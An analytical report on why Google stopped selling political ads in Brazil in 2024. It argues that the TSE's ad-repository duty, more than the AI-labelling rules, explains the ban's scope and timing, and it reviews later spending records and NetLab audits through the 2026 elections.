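# Google's withdrawal from political advertising in Brazil, 2024

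## What Google announced in April 2024 and what the court required

In April 2024 Google announced that it would stop carrying political advertising in Brazil from 1 May, five months before the municipal elections. The company cited new campaign rules from the Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE). The ban was still in place at the general elections of October 2026.

The court issued the rules in a single document, Resolution 23.732 of 27 February 2024, which amended its standing campaign rules, Resolution 23.610 of 2019. Some of its articles govern campaign material made with AI. Others govern the sale of political advertising and require platforms that sell it to keep a public, searchable record of the political ads they carry. The two sets of articles apply to different people, took effect on different dates, and do not both stop applying when a company stops selling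 ads. This casts doubt on several press reports that treated Google's exit as a reaction to the AI articles.

### A court that writes campaign rules

The TSE runs Brazil's national elections, judges electoral disputes and issues rules that bind candidates, parties and platforms. According to DFRLab's *Regulating the use of AI for Brazilian elections* (2024), the October 2024 vote involved more than 150 million people choosing mayors and councillors in 5,568 municipalities.

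Article 105 of the 1997 elections law allows the court to issue the instructions needed to carry out that law, after a public hearing with the parties, as long as it does not restrict rights or create new sanctions. Only resolutions published by 5 March of an election year apply to that year's vote, which explains the February rush. Lawyers argue about what counts as carrying out the law. Observatorio Legislativo CELE's *Judicial Activism or Democratic Safeguard?* takes the orthodox view that a judicial body's rules should not create new law.

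Congress had left a gap, though. *Eleições e plataformas digitais* (Bragatto and Gonzales, 2025) recounts how Bill 2630, which would have set transparency and liability rules for platform companies, stalled after the companies campaigned against it in May 2023. The bill's rapporteur acknowledged that the TSE had drawn on the bill. Justice Cármen Lúcia, then the court's vice-president, prepared the 2024 text. She published a draft in early January, heard comments on 25 January, and adopted 58 suggestions in full and 96 in part. She rejected 243.

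Brazil also limits who may advertise. Boosting (*impulsionamento*) means paying a platform to show content to more people, and includes paid placement in search results. Private citizens may not pay to boost campaign content. The candidate, party or federation that pays must be the one that benefits, and attack ads are banned. Before the official campaign opens in mid-August, parties and would-be candidates may boost political content only if they buy directly from the platform, spend moderately and do not explicitly ask for votes.

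Campaigns could buy ads beside search results, on YouTube and elsewhere through Google Ads and Display & Video 360, Google's tool for managing larger ad purchases. In 2022 Google began publishing a transparency report on Brazilian political ads. It had offered such reports in other countries since 2018, according to Gonzales (2025) in *Contribuição para audiência pública sobre propaganda eleitoral*. The Brazilian report covered ads about candidates for federal office and later added state candidates, according to Digital Watch's *Google to cease political ads in Brazil ahead of 2024 electoral resolutions*. Neither group includes candidates for mayor or city councillor, the offices up for election in 2024.

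### The announcement and the reasons given

Google announced its withdrawal from political advertising in Brazil on Wednesday 24 April 2024. That is the date on its notice, although a local report by Itabira Online dates that Wednesday to the 23rd. The notice, *Update to Political Content policy (April 2024)* (2024), prohibits ads with "Political-electoral content as regulated by TSE Resolution 23,732/2024", followed by a list of subjects. Ads already in the company's archive would stay public.

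A second notice, addressed to merchants, gave the starting date as 1 May. Google's *Policy update* (2024) also extended the ban to Shopping ads and local inventory ads, the formats in which shops list their goods. Sellers of political party T-shirts, for example, presumably had to check whether the ban covered their ads.

Google said little about its reasons. In a press statement reproduced by Itabira Online, it tied the change to the electoral resolutions "coming into force" in May, affirmed a global commitment to election integrity and promised further dialogue with the authorities. The statement mentions neither AI nor the ad record. Ana Paula Marques (2024) gave more detail in *Google vai proibir anúncios políticos*, published in the newspaper *Correio da Manhã*. She reported that Google claimed technical difficulty in complying with two demands, real-time monitoring of ads and specific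 search tools, and found the court's definition of political content too broad. All three complaints concern the advertising rules, though they come from a reporter's paraphrase and not a signed explanation.

Other outlets attributed Google's decision to different parts of the same resolution. Itabira Online wrote that Google had acted because of the resolution, which it described as meant to restrict AI and fight false claims, and went on to discuss deepfakes and chatbots. The Rio Times gave English readers the same explanation. Neither report mentions the ad record. Digital Watch led its account of the resolution with the ad record and left AI out.

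### The rules on AI

The resolution defines synthetic content broadly, as any image, video, audio, text or virtual object that digital technology, including AI, has generated or significantly modified. Three articles contain most of the relevant requirements.

Article 9-B requires whoever is responsible for campaign material to label its use of AI. If the material uses AI to create, replace, merge or overlay images or sounds, it must disclose, explicitly and prominently, that the content is fabricated or manipulated and which technology was used. Audio needs the notice at the start, still images need a watermark and a mention in the audio description, video needs all three, and printed matter needs the notice on every page. Adjustments to picture or sound quality are exempt, as are logos and the common montages that show a candidate and an ally in one photograph. Campaign chatbots and avatars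 also need the label, and they may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

Article 9-C prohibits some content even if it is labelled. Campaigns may not use fabricated or manipulated content to spread notoriously false or decontextualised facts that could upset the balance of the race or the integrity of the vote. The article also bans deepfakes, meaning synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice in order to help or harm a candidacy. This ban applies whether the person is living, dead or fictitious, and even if they consented. The penalty is loss of the candidate's registration or, after the election, of the seat. The TSE's president at the time, Alexandre de Moraes, publicised that penalty widely. His warning as reported in JURIST's *Brazil electoral authority warns against employing artificial intelligence in electoral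 campaigning* (2024) is about AI used to attack opponents, but Article 9-C equally bans deepfakes meant to help a candidate.

Under article 9-E, platforms share civil and administrative liability during the election period if they fail to immediately take down certain kinds of content, including AI-made or otherwise manipulated content that breaks the labelling rules (item V). This was a change from the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, which had generally made a platform liable for users' posts only after it ignored a court order. Bragatto and Gonzales concede that critics were right to see a conflict between the two. A company could reasonably have objected strongly to article 9-E, but the article applies to content on the service whether or not anybody paid to promote it.

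### The rules on advertising

Article 9-D, paragraph 1, bars platforms from selling boosting, including search placement, for notoriously false or gravely decontextualised claims that could harm the integrity of the electoral process. A fake polling date would qualify, but an exaggerated claim about road repairs probably would not. If such an ad runs anyway, the court may order the platform to carry a correction with the same reach, free of charge.

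Another clause, article 28, covers search advertising, Google's core business. It forbids a campaign to buy a rival's name or nickname as a search keyword, even for a positive ad about itself. This clause drew the only recorded dissent in the court's vote. Article 29 requires the platform itself to switch off paid campaign ads from 48 hours before the election until 24 hours after it.

The heaviest obligation is article 27-A. Any platform that boosts political-electoral content must keep an ad repository, a public database that shows in real time what each ad contains, what it costs, who is paying and what kinds of people make up its audience. The platform must also provide:

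- search by keyword, topic and advertiser name;
- precise figures for spending, dates and people reached, with the targeting criteria the advertiser chose;
- an API, that is, an interface through which outside researchers can collect the data automatically.

The scope of the duty depends on paragraph 1, which defines political-electoral content as anything about elections, parties, officeholders, candidates, government proposals, bills, voting or other political rights, "regardless of the classification made by the platform". This includes a charity's ad about a pending bill and, on a plain reading, a magazine's promoted interview with a senator. The duty applies permanently, including in years without an election. It is also a condition of accreditation, the registration with the electoral courts that a platform needs before it may sell boosting to campaigns. Google later said in its *Plano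 de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan for the court, that it had not sought accreditation because of its ban.

Article 3-B of the January draft contained little of that detail. TSE's *Análise de Contribuições* (2024), which sets the draft beside the public's comments, shows a single sentence there requiring platforms to maintain transparency tools covering ads, amounts and payers. The draft already included a recognisable version of the duty to label AI content, so companies had more warning of the labels than of the API.

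Platforms already in the business had 60 days to comply, until 3 May 2024. Under its article 6, the resolution took effect on official publication, and it appears in TSE's *Diário da Justiça Eletrônico do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral* (2024) for Monday 4 March. NetLab UFRJ (2024), a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro that audits advertising on digital platforms, put the deadline at the end of April, and a later report in Itabira Online gives 1 March as the date the resolution took effect, which implies the same deadline. The earlier dates probably come from the signed copy, TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024), which bears Cármen Lúcia's electronic signature of 1 March.

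### One candidate's video

A first-time candidate for city council in September 2024 might make a thirty-second video about a street the city hasn't repaired, and use an image generator to show the same street with fresh paving and working lights.

If YouTube still sold ads to campaigns and the candidate bought one, she would have to open the video with a notice that the scene is artificial, name the technology, and add a watermark and an audio description. *Manual do candidato propaganda eleitoral 2024* (2024), from the regional electoral court in Goiás (TRE-GO), lists the same formats for candidates. The buyer would have to be the candidate or her party. Google would need accreditation, and it would have to enter the ad in the repository with the price, the payer, the audience and the targeting, and keep that information current. If she forgot the label, Google would have to take the ad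 down or share the liability.

Suppose the candidate uploads the video to her campaign channel instead of running it as an ad. Her duties hardly change, because campaign material of any kind must carry the label. Google does not have to enter the video in the repository or obtain accreditation. It must still remove an unlabelled version, on its own initiative or on a court's order, and article 9-E makes it liable during the election period if it fails to act immediately. Candidates must also register their official channels with the electoral courts, and article 28 requires platforms to exclude those channels and the campaign's posts on them from recommendations, except for lawful paid boosting. The campaign therefore cannot rely on YouTube's recommendations to reach viewers, and boosting was the lawful way around that restriction.

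Next she replaces the narration with a clone of a popular retired mayor's voice, with his agreement. This is a deepfake made to help a candidacy, so it is banned even with his consent and a label. She could lose her registration, or her seat if she wins, whether or not she paid to promote the video. As worded, the ban would also cover a clone of her own voice.

Google's legal position on the clone is slightly unclear. Item V of article 9-E covers content that breaks the labelling rules, which a perfectly labelled clone arguably does not, although article 9-C forbids the clone outright. A court can certainly order its removal, and a cautious platform would remove it without waiting for an order. This is true whether or not the clone runs as a paid ad. If it does, the repository entry would also show the public how much the candidate spent on it and how many people it reached.

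Google stopped offering the two paid versions on 1 May 2024, but the two uploads remained, along with every duty attached to them.

### How much the wording gives away

The list of subjects in Google's notice is very nearly a translation of article 27-A.

| Article 27-A, paragraph 1 | Google's ban |
|---|---|
| elections | elections |
| parties, federations and coalitions | the same |
| elective offices | elected positions |
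| people who hold elective office | absent |
| candidates | absent |
| government proposals | the same |
| bills | legislative bills |
| voting and other political rights | the same |
| matters related to the electoral process | the same |

Google did not explain the two omissions in either notice. They may not matter much, since an ad for a candidate is already about an election.

The court wrote this definition "for the purposes of this article", which sets out the repository duty. Google adopted the definition, so its ban covered almost exactly the same ads as that duty. The dates also match. The AI articles took effect on 4 March with no grace period, so they had been in force for seven weeks by late April. The repository requirements were the only part of the resolution that fell due in early May, two days after Google's ban began. When Google spoke of resolutions coming into force in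 May, it was therefore describing the repository deadline, intentionally or not.

A company worried mainly about synthetic content in political ads could have banned only that content. A partial ban would not avoid Article 27-A, because the article applies to every political ad, however it was made.

Google would have needed a definition of political advertising to leave the market for any reason, including worry about AI, and the court had just supplied one. Leaving also reduced its AI risk somewhat, because it was no longer exposed to the ban on boosting false claims, some of which will be AI-made. Google's complaint about the definition's breadth is also weaker than it looks. Bragatto and Gonzales point out that a platform has to identify political ads correctly whether it permits or refuses them. Having banned the whole category, Google still had to do the sorting it had complained of,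 but it no longer had to publish the results.

The wording and the date are good evidence of which duty Google designed the ban to avoid. They do not show whether Google would have kept running political ads in Brazil if the court had passed only the AI articles, and the company has not said.

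## How the court, campaigns, researchers and rival platforms responded

The court apparently did not publicly press Google for a fuller explanation. No reply to the April announcement has surfaced from Alexandre de Moraes, then the TSE's president, or from Cármen Lúcia, who prepared the resolution. But both had defended the rules before Google left, and Bragatto and Gonzales transcribe their remarks.

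Opening the court's year in early 2024, Moraes called platform services "one of the great problems of contemporary democracies". He mainly criticised algorithms that steer voters towards content in ways outsiders cannot inspect. He wanted Congress to pass a general law but said the court would regulate the coming election regardless. At the February session that adopted the resolution, Cármen Lúcia said the court was inventing nothing. She argued that the Constitution gives companies a social function, so owning a platform carries obligations, including a duty of care. Her argument covered both the new liability for content and the ad repository.

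Moraes's complaint is only loosely related to the repository, because neither a record of paid ads nor a label on AI content can show why YouTube recommends one unpaid video over another.

### An agreement with nothing about ads

Three months after the ban began, the court and Google signed a cooperation agreement for the same election. Fábio Coelho signed for Google Brasil on 5 August 2024, and Cármen Lúcia, by then the court's president, signed the next morning. The agreement, which the TSE (2024) published as memorandum 33/2024, ran until the end of the year.

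Google promised to direct users to official information on registering and voting, feature civic apps in its Play Store, and publish a page of search trends. It also promised to train court staff, judges, parties and fact-checkers. Google agreed to receive reports about individual posts from the court's disinformation centre, but would assess them under its own policies. The agreement does not mention political advertising, the ad repository or AI labels. It involved no payment, and either side could end it at any time by written notice.

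These commitments are modest, and the reporting channel may have mattered least. Meta (2024) reported after the election that, under a similar arrangement, complaints made through the court's portal and its own channel led to action against fewer than 100 posts and accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads from August to October.

The court probably valued Google for its search engine. *After banning political ads, Google will prioritize information from the TSE* (Silva, 2024) summarises a June story in the newspaper *O Globo* about the coming agreement. Google told the newspaper that its panel of election results had drawn 30% of the country's search traffic on the day of the last presidential election. The court has to tell the whole electorate where and how to vote, so it has good reason to stay on good terms with Google, whatever it thinks of the ad ban.

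The court signed such agreements both with platforms that sold political ads and with platforms that refused them. The TSE's *Memorando de Entendimento* with Meta has the same purpose as Google's, and its *Memorando de Entendimento* with the video app Kwai covers voter information and live broadcasts. Gusmão (2026) reports in *Eleições 2026* that the court signed agreements again for the 2026 elections, with seven companies including Google and X.

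Bragatto and Gonzales see Google's exit from political ads as a sign that the company was retreating from cooperation with electoral authorities, or even abandoning it. The memorandum is evidence against abandonment, but "retreat" seems a fair description where advertising is concerned.

### What a first-time candidate lost

An opinion column in Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian political news site, argued that Google's decision would hurt first-time candidates for city council most. These candidates have little money and no public profile, and Google Ads and YouTube had let them advertise to chosen voters at a cost they could control. Without those tools, the column argued, the advantage passes to well-known candidates and the larger parties behind them.

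According to the same column, candidates could still pay to boost content on other social networks, livestream, post useful material about local policy, hand out leaflets and hold public meetings. The column also raised the possibility of reviving a more informative kind of campaigning.

How much newcomers lost depends on how many of them had been buying Google ads, and the column gives no figures for this. Google's own archive couldn't have provided those figures because it left out municipal candidates.

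Losing YouTube ads probably hurt campaigns more than losing search ads. A YouTube ad can reach people in one city who have never heard of the candidate, while search ads work best for candidates whom voters already look up. An unknown candidate might have bought a famous rival's name as a search keyword, but the court had just banned that. The unpaid substitutes are also weaker than they may seem, because the limits on recommending campaign channels mean even a good video may reach few people beyond existing followers.

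Campaigns could still buy ads on Meta's networks, which may well have been enough in a small-town council race. Both newcomers and incumbents still had fewer companies to buy ads from. The column's claim that this matters less to incumbents is plausible but still only a prediction.

### Was the court legislating?

Lawyers argued mostly about a different part of the resolution, article 9-E. Observatorio Legislativo CELE reports that the public consultation drew 80 oral and 945 written contributions, and that participants were surprised to find the article in the final text because none of the drafts they had commented on contained it. According to the Observatorio, the article's liability rule contradicts both the Marco Civil and the elections law, which repeats the Marco Civil's court-order rule for campaign material. It also expected platforms to protect themselves by deleting lawful speech.

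Conselho Digital, a group that represents platform companies, had published much the same legal objection in March 2024. A policy note, *Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo*, called for a legal campaign to have the provisions it examined declared unconstitutional, or for pressure on legislators to repeal the resolution after the elections. In the meantime, it recommended guidance for judges and prosecutors, and legal help for local journalists convicted under the rules.

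The court could defend its general authority by pointing to article 57-J of the elections law, which the preamble to the resolution, as published by the TSE, cites along with article 105. Congress added article 57-J in 2017, and it requires the court to regulate online campaigning in light of the technology available at each election. This gives the court fairly broad authority to make rules on boosting, and perhaps on AI labels, but it is much harder to read as permission to replace a liability rule that Congress wrote into the same law.

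Orlando Silva, the federal deputy who had steered the stalled platform bill, defended the court. In remarks that Bragatto and Gonzales quote, he conceded that the resolution strayed into legislative territory and was incomplete, but said it drew respectfully on two bills before Congress, his own and one on AI. He argued that nothing else could be expected when Congress fails to act. This argument is persuasive politically but weaker legally, because a stalled bill explains why a court stepped in without giving it any more power to do so.

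We can't infer much about Google's decision from these criticisms, because the critics mainly attacked a rule that would still apply to Google after it left the ad market. The Observatorio worried about judicial lawmaking but called the ad repository an advance in transparency and the AI labels reasonable.

Support for the repository also came from inside the electoral courts. Lopes and Britto Neta (2024), in *A propaganda eleitoral digital no Brasil e a transparência no impulsionamento*, argue that the public should be able to check how campaigns spend money on boosting and choose their audiences. Both work for the regional electoral court in Bahia and wrote for the TSE's journal, so they are hardly neutral. But their point is sound, because the advertising expenses that candidates already declared to the courts do not show what an ad said or who saw it.

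Google reportedly complained that the court defined political content too broadly, an objection that bears more directly on the ad ban. Meta's experience is the best available test of this objection, because its own category, "social issues, elections or politics", is about as wide as the court's. From August to October 2024, Meta accepted and labelled more than 1.7 million such ads in Brazil and removed more than 420,000 for breaking its policy on them, roughly one removal for every four ads accepted.

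A large platform can therefore apply a broad definition, but enforcing it takes a lot of work. During the pauses in campaign advertising around the two voting days, Meta found about 43,000 political ads whose buyers had not declared them, and rejected most before they ran. These are the company's own counts, and they don't show how many political ads its systems missed or whether its category matches the court's definition in borderline cases, such as a charity's ad about a bill.

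### Checking a ban from outside

Researchers at NetLab, the advertising-audit laboratory in Rio, objected that the ban had mainly reduced transparency about advertising on Google's platforms rather than the amount of political advertising. Bragatto and Gonzales quote this conclusion in their article. When they completed it in 2025, Google's archive of Brazilian political ads contained nothing later than April 2024.

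The ban makes it harder for researchers to find political ads on Google's services. When Google sold political ads, it identified them and put those within its policy into an archive, where anyone could look for mistakes. Under the ban, Google rejects the ads it recognises as political. It has no reason to file the ones it misses as political, so researchers have to look for them among all its other ads, without a dedicated archive.

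Outside researchers can partly check the ban. NetLab found political ads that Google had failed to block and, Silva reports, judged the company's enforcement neither consistent nor efficient. But finding individual violations doesn't give a failure rate. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many political ads buyers submitted and how many Google blocked, and only Google has both numbers.

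A ban that stops most political ads can still be worth having. It would leave researchers worse off but might benefit voters, depending on what the ads said. NetLab's objection is strongest against any claim that refusing political ads serves the same purpose as disclosing them. The court wanted voters to see who was paying to persuade them, and they lose that information when an ad gets past the ban.

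### What the other platforms chose

Google was not the only company to refuse political ads in Brazil in 2024, but most of the others had different starting points.

| Platform | Before the resolution | During the 2024 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Google | sold political ads | refused them |
| X | sold ads on political subjects, but not campaign ads | refused both |
| Meta | sold political ads | sold political ads |
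| TikTok | refused them | refused them |
| Kwai | refused them | refused them |

X is the closest parallel to Google. A news-agency report carried by Itabira Online found that X still listed Brazil among the countries where it allowed political-content ads on Monday 29 April, but had removed it by the end of the court's 60-day compliance period that week, leaving thirteen countries. Brazil was already missing from a separate list of countries where X sold campaign ads. Bragatto and Gonzales describe X as moving in the opposite direction to Google because it lifted its worldwide ban on political ads in August 2023. That is true of X's global policy, but by May 2024 the description no longer applied to Brazil.

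X's conflict with Moraes is an obvious rival explanation. In early April, X's owner, Elon Musk, accused Moraes of censorship and called him a dictator. Moraes responded by adding Musk to an existing inquiry into "digital militias", organised groups accused of attacking democratic institutions online. Police then said that X was letting blocked accounts broadcast live, which the company blamed on a technical fault. The conflict grew, and Brazil's Supreme Court had X blocked nationwide from August to October.

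The feud may have made X less willing to spend money on compliance, but it doesn't explain the timing very well. It had been running for weeks, and dropping a minor line of advertising would have been an odd way to fight a judge. The news report gives no reason from the company. X was not selling campaign ads in Brazil, so the AI rules for campaign material had little bearing on the ads it dropped. The repository duty, with its wider definition, did cover those ads. X's withdrawal is therefore modest evidence that the transparency rules could by themselves lead a platform to withdraw.

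Meta kept accepting political ads, and its report describes applying both sets of rules together. Advertisers declared AI use in more than 26,000 political ads, about 1.5% of those accepted, and Meta labelled them. The true share may be higher, because the figure depends on advertisers' honesty and Meta requires disclosure only when an image, video or recording looks or sounds real. Labelling still looks like the lighter task, because Meta only had to add a notice to the ads whose buyers had declared AI use, while it had to identify and document the other 1.7 million whether or not they involved AI.

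Accreditation with the electoral courts is harder to trace. Meta was legally required to register, but its report does not mention registering. Pontalti, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Integridade da informação nas eleições e plataformas digitais*, recommend that the TSE create a public, searchable list of registered platforms, which suggests that voters and campaigns had no easy way to check whether a platform had registered. They also found no relevant cases on the registration rule. Kwai had a cooperation agreement with the court, which is not an accreditation, but it did not need one because it refused political ads.

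The only evidence that a large platform could comply is Meta's example, and Meta had a head start. It had sold political ads in Brazil under its own transparency rules since 2018, and its searchable ad library already covered social issues as well as candidates. Google would have had to extend its narrower report to municipal races and to ads about bills and political rights, all within 60 days. Meta's figures also do not show that its library met every requirement on the court's list, such as precise spending for each ad. If the court accepted less, Google may have feared requirements that nobody enforced.

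Google's claim of technical difficulty was believable in April 2024, given the deadline. It is a much weaker explanation for the ban still being in force in October 2026, after the company had two and a half years to build the database.

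## What spending records and ad audits show for the 2024 and 2026 elections

Google gave its latest formal account of the ban in the compliance plan it filed with the TSE for the 2026 elections. The 96-page plan is mostly about YouTube, Search and the Gemini chatbot, and covers advertising last, in less than three pages. In that part, Google repeats its list of banned subjects and says the ban still stands, which is why it did not register to sell campaign ads.

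### An empty page as proof

The plan cites the political section of Google's ad archive as evidence that the ban works. That section shows no ads for Brazil between 1 May 2024 and 31 July 2026, which Google presents as confirmation that no political ads ran.

The page confirms very little, because it lists only ads that Google has classed as political, and Google rejects those under the ban. Political ads that Google fails to recognise run as ordinary advertising and do not appear on the page, however many there are.

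Counts of rejected ads and suspended advertisers would have been better evidence. The plan's advertising section gives neither, although the plan reports elsewhere how many YouTube videos Google removed in each country. Google invites users to report political ads it missed, using the menu on each ad. Its staff review these reports, and advertisers can lose their accounts for serious or repeated violations. But users have to know that Google bans these ads in Brazil in order to report them as violations, and most voters presumably don't know about the ban.

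Political ads that end up in the general part of Google's archive are hard to find. *Índice de Transparência da Publicidade nas Plataformas de Redes Sociais* (Santini, Salles and colleagues, 2024), produced at NetLab, graded eight platforms on the advertising data they offered in Brazil. It found that researchers could look up non-political ads in Google's archive only from verified advertisers, only for the past year, and only by the advertiser's registered name. They could not search the ads themselves for a word such as "vereador" (city councillor). To find a candidate's ad bought by a marketing agency, a researcher would already need to know the agency's name.

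Google scored 8.2 out of 100. Meta scored highest, with 49.8, and TikTok, Kwai, X and Pinterest scored zero. Six months after the repository deadline, Meta's library still gave spending and reach only in very wide ranges, which were less precise than the resolution requires, yet Meta kept selling political ads. The duty was therefore less demanding in practice than the resolution's text suggested, though Google's lawyers could hardly have counted on that in April 2024.

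### What campaigns declared

Candidates and parties report to the electoral courts how much they spend and which companies they pay. Macia (2026), in *Gastos eleitorais com Meta batem recorde em segunda eleição sem anúncios*, added up the payments to Google and Meta. Google received R$140.94 million over the elections of 2018, 2020 and 2022, including about R$126 million (89.7%) in 2022. Meta received R$520.9 million in 2026, more than any other supplier and a third more than the R$389.9 million it received in the previous four elections combined.

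Inflation accounts for some of that gap. In September 2026 prices, Meta's total for the four earlier elections is about R$461 million, and the 2026 total exceeds it by 13% rather than 33.6%. The comparison also mixes the elections for mayors and councillors in 2020 and 2024 with those for president, governors and legislators in 2018, 2022 and 2026, so it makes more sense to compare 2026 with 2022.

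Macia does not give Meta's total for 2022, but we can estimate it because Macia describes Facebook and Google as practically tied as suppliers "that year". The phrase could refer to 2022 or 2020. If it meant 2020, Facebook would have earned only about R$7 million then, far less than the roughly R$35 million (in 2026 reais) that Macia's percentages imply for 2018. The table therefore assumes the likelier reading, 2022.

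| Declared campaign spending | 2022 | 2022, in 2026 reais | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about R$126 million | about R$152 million | about R$0.05 million |
| Meta | about R$126 million (inferred) | about R$152 million | R$520.9 million |
| Both | about R$253 million | about R$304 million | about R$521 million |

On the same assumption, the municipal elections of 2020 and 2024 together brought Meta about R$274 million in 2026 reais. The published figures do not separate the two elections. Even if campaigns had spent all of that in 2024, Meta's revenue from campaigns in 2026 would be nearly twice as large.

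Some of Google's revenue probably moved to Meta, but even if all of Google's 2022 revenue had gone to Meta in 2026, it would explain only about two-fifths of Meta's growth in the table. After inflation, campaigns spent roughly 70% more on the two companies combined than they had four years earlier, even though Google sold hardly any ads. Spending on boosting was also growing fast before the ban, with Google's revenue rising almost seventeenfold between 2020 and 2022. The court's limits on recommending campaign accounts may also have led candidates to pay for reach.

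Spending by the presidential campaigns shows the same pattern. In 2022 Jair Bolsonaro's campaign spent R$27.8 million on Google and R$5.18 million on Meta, and Lula's spent R$22.9 million and R$1.8 million. Together they supplied about 40% of Google's campaign revenue that year. In 2026 Lula's campaign paid Meta R$13.5 million, and the campaign of Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, paid it R$18.5 million. Both sums are far more than the same camps had paid Meta before, but after inflation each is less than half of what that camp spent on the two companies together in 2022. The campaigns that had relied most on Google therefore replaced only part of what they lost, at least on Meta, and most of Meta's growth came from other candidates.

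These figures also show that Google gave up little revenue at first. When it announced the ban in April 2024, the next election was municipal, and the previous municipal election had brought it only about R$7 million. A company of Google's size would not need a very burdensome rule to give up that amount. The 2022 figure was much larger, but still small for Google. Losses this small are consistent with an exit over the ad repository or almost any other rule, so revenue alone cannot show which rule drove the decision.

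Judged by the campaigns' own accounts, the ban had eliminated nearly all spending on Google ads by 2026. NetLab found 23 candidates who had declared buying Google ads that year, for a total of R$54,654.51, according to Bahia Notícias' *Google descumpre regras do TSE e veicula propaganda eleitoral proibida*, which carries a report from the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*. That is about 0.04% of what campaigns declared spending on Google in 2022, with or without an adjustment for inflation.

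### Auditing the bans of 2024

During the 2022 campaign, NetLab UFRJ's *Irregularidades e opacidade nos anúncios do Google* (2022) reported possible irregularities in political ads, which Google still sold openly, and gaps in the data in Google's ad archive. Google already had trouble classifying ads before the ban, and the ban made that trouble harder to see.

Silva reports that a month after the ban began, NetLab researchers had identified seven advertisers still running political-electoral content on Google. In July, NetLab UFRJ's fuller assessment, *Google Reduces Transparency of Political Ads in Brazil and Disobeys TSE Resolution* (2024), concluded that the ban might not keep political ads off Google's services, and that nobody outside the company could check this systematically without keyword search. The title's claim that Google disobeyed the resolution is debatable, because the repository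 duty binds only platforms that sell political boosting. The claim holds only if enough ads get through that Google is, in effect, still selling it.

Even a few political ads that get past Google's ban can matter, as one from August 2024 shows. While Pablo Marçal was running for mayor of São Paulo, his wife's makeup artist paid for a Google ad leading to his campaign website, *The Intercept Brasil* found (Campos da Silva, 2024, *Pablo Marçal's wife's makeup artist paid for illegal campaign ad on Google*). The ad would have been illegal on any platform because a third party paid for it. Google's ban also gave it an advantage, because rivals who obeyed the rules could not buy a competing ad.

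LinkedIn also bans political ads, but it keeps a public library of all its ads. NetLab UFRJ's *LinkedIn* confirms that researchers in Brazil can query that library automatically for every type of ad. NetLab UFRJ's *Political Ads on Linkedin During the 2024 Municipal Elections* (2025) covers 273 ads that contained political or electoral terms and ran between 1 May and 7 October 2024. The laboratory judged 87 of them (31.9%) to be political-electoral under the court's definition. It also counted 40 that mentioned appointed officials, such as ministers.

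The 31.9% does not measure how often LinkedIn's ban failed, because the researchers had already selected ads with political vocabulary and could not see the ads that LinkedIn rejected. The 87 ads referred to elected officeholders, bills or public policies, so the category can include ads that have little to do with asking for votes. This gives some support to Google's reported complaint that the definition was too broad, since a reviewer looking for campaign slogans would miss many of these ads.

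A definition of political advertising limited to candidates, however, would leave out ads about bills, including those from the platforms themselves. NetLab UFRJ's slides for Brazil's Senate, *Integridade eleitoral e as falhas na governança das plataformas digitais*, report that platform companies ran ads promoting their own case just before the planned vote on Bill 2630 in 2023, in breach of their own advertising policies. Google's blog received more than a million visits on 1 May, the day before the planned vote.

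TikTok was harder to audit than LinkedIn because it offered no ad library for Brazil. For *‘It’s Easy to Make a Million’* (2025), NetLab UFRJ used TikTok's library for the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom instead. It searched for all ten candidates for mayor of São Paulo and found 137 ads that mentioned or promoted Marçal. Many were in Portuguese and came from Brazilian advertisers, so NetLab considers it highly likely that they ran in Brazil, but it could not confirm this for all of them.

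TikTok disputed the inference. *More than a hundred pro-Marçal ads circulated on TikTok* (Campos da Silva, 2024) reports that when an earlier count stood at 108 ads with more than a million views, the company replied that it had removed them all and that most had circulated only outside Brazil. The European library isn't enough to settle the dispute, and it could also have missed any ads that ran only in Brazil, so the true number there might be lower or higher than 137.

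### Voting day, October 2026

During the first round on 4 October 2026, NetLab checked whether platforms observed the blackout on paid campaign ads around voting day. Its researchers searched the platforms' ad libraries, both by hand and automatically, for terms related to candidates and the election. Cardoso (2026) reports the results in *Big techs descumprem regras eleitorais no dia da votação, diz estudo*.

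NetLab found 568 ads running unlawfully on Meta's services, 18 active election ads on Kwai, and one on Google, which it had first spotted the day before. It also found 45 Kwai ads that had apparently been extended to voting day, but could not fully confirm these because Kwai's exported data did not match its ad library.

Google told the news agency Agência Brasil that the study "proves that our teams successfully prevented abuse," and that this was why the researchers had found only one ad. The claim is partly fair, because a ban should leave fewer violations on voting day, and this one probably did. Meta had sold political ads throughout the campaign and had to switch off a huge number of them, while Google had no authorised campaign ads to switch off.

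But the researchers could search Meta's library by keyword and not Google's, so the gap between 568 and one reflects how easily they could search each company's ads as well as how many unlawful ads each was running. Meta's library had flaws too, showing some ads as inactive in one view and active in another. Meta said the sample did not reflect the scale of its election work.

In 2024, Kwai refused political ads and, like Google, called the court's measures technically impossible, according to NetLab UFRJ. It scored zero in NetLab's index that November. By October 2026, it was selling election ads and had a public ad library, though the library's data were faulty. If Kwai could build a library in under two years, technical difficulty is not a credible reason for Google's continued absence. Cost, legal risk or a dislike of disclosure would each explain it better.

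Six other ads on Meta imitated the electoral court and offered voting by phone, which does not exist. Some led to sites that asked for the voter's taxpayer number. The advertising rules and AI labels do little against this sort of fraud because a swindler won't declare that an ad is political or uses AI. NetLab's Senate slides cite its 2024 study of scam ads that used AI-manipulated images of Brazilian politicians, which found that Meta had failed to remove 26% of them.

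NetLab also checked unpaid content. On 3 and 4 October its researchers saw YouTube recommend 17 videos by six candidates, despite the court's limits on recommending campaign channels. TikTok recommended 18 videos by seven candidates, and Instagram recommended none.

### Twenty-three candidates and an incomplete archive

The study reported on 5 December 2026 is NetLab's most direct test of the ban because it checks candidates' declared payments to Google against the ads in Google's archive. Because the archive has no keyword search, the researchers also ran exploratory searches from 16 August to 22 October for advertisers whose registered names contained election-related expressions.

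The accounts filed with the court hardly matched the ad archive. The researchers found ads for only four of the 23 candidates with declared spending. They also found two advertisers in the archive who did not appear in the accounts. *Google exibiu anúncios eleitorais no Brasil e pode ter descumprido regras* (Fraga, 2026) reports that the study identified nine election ads in all.

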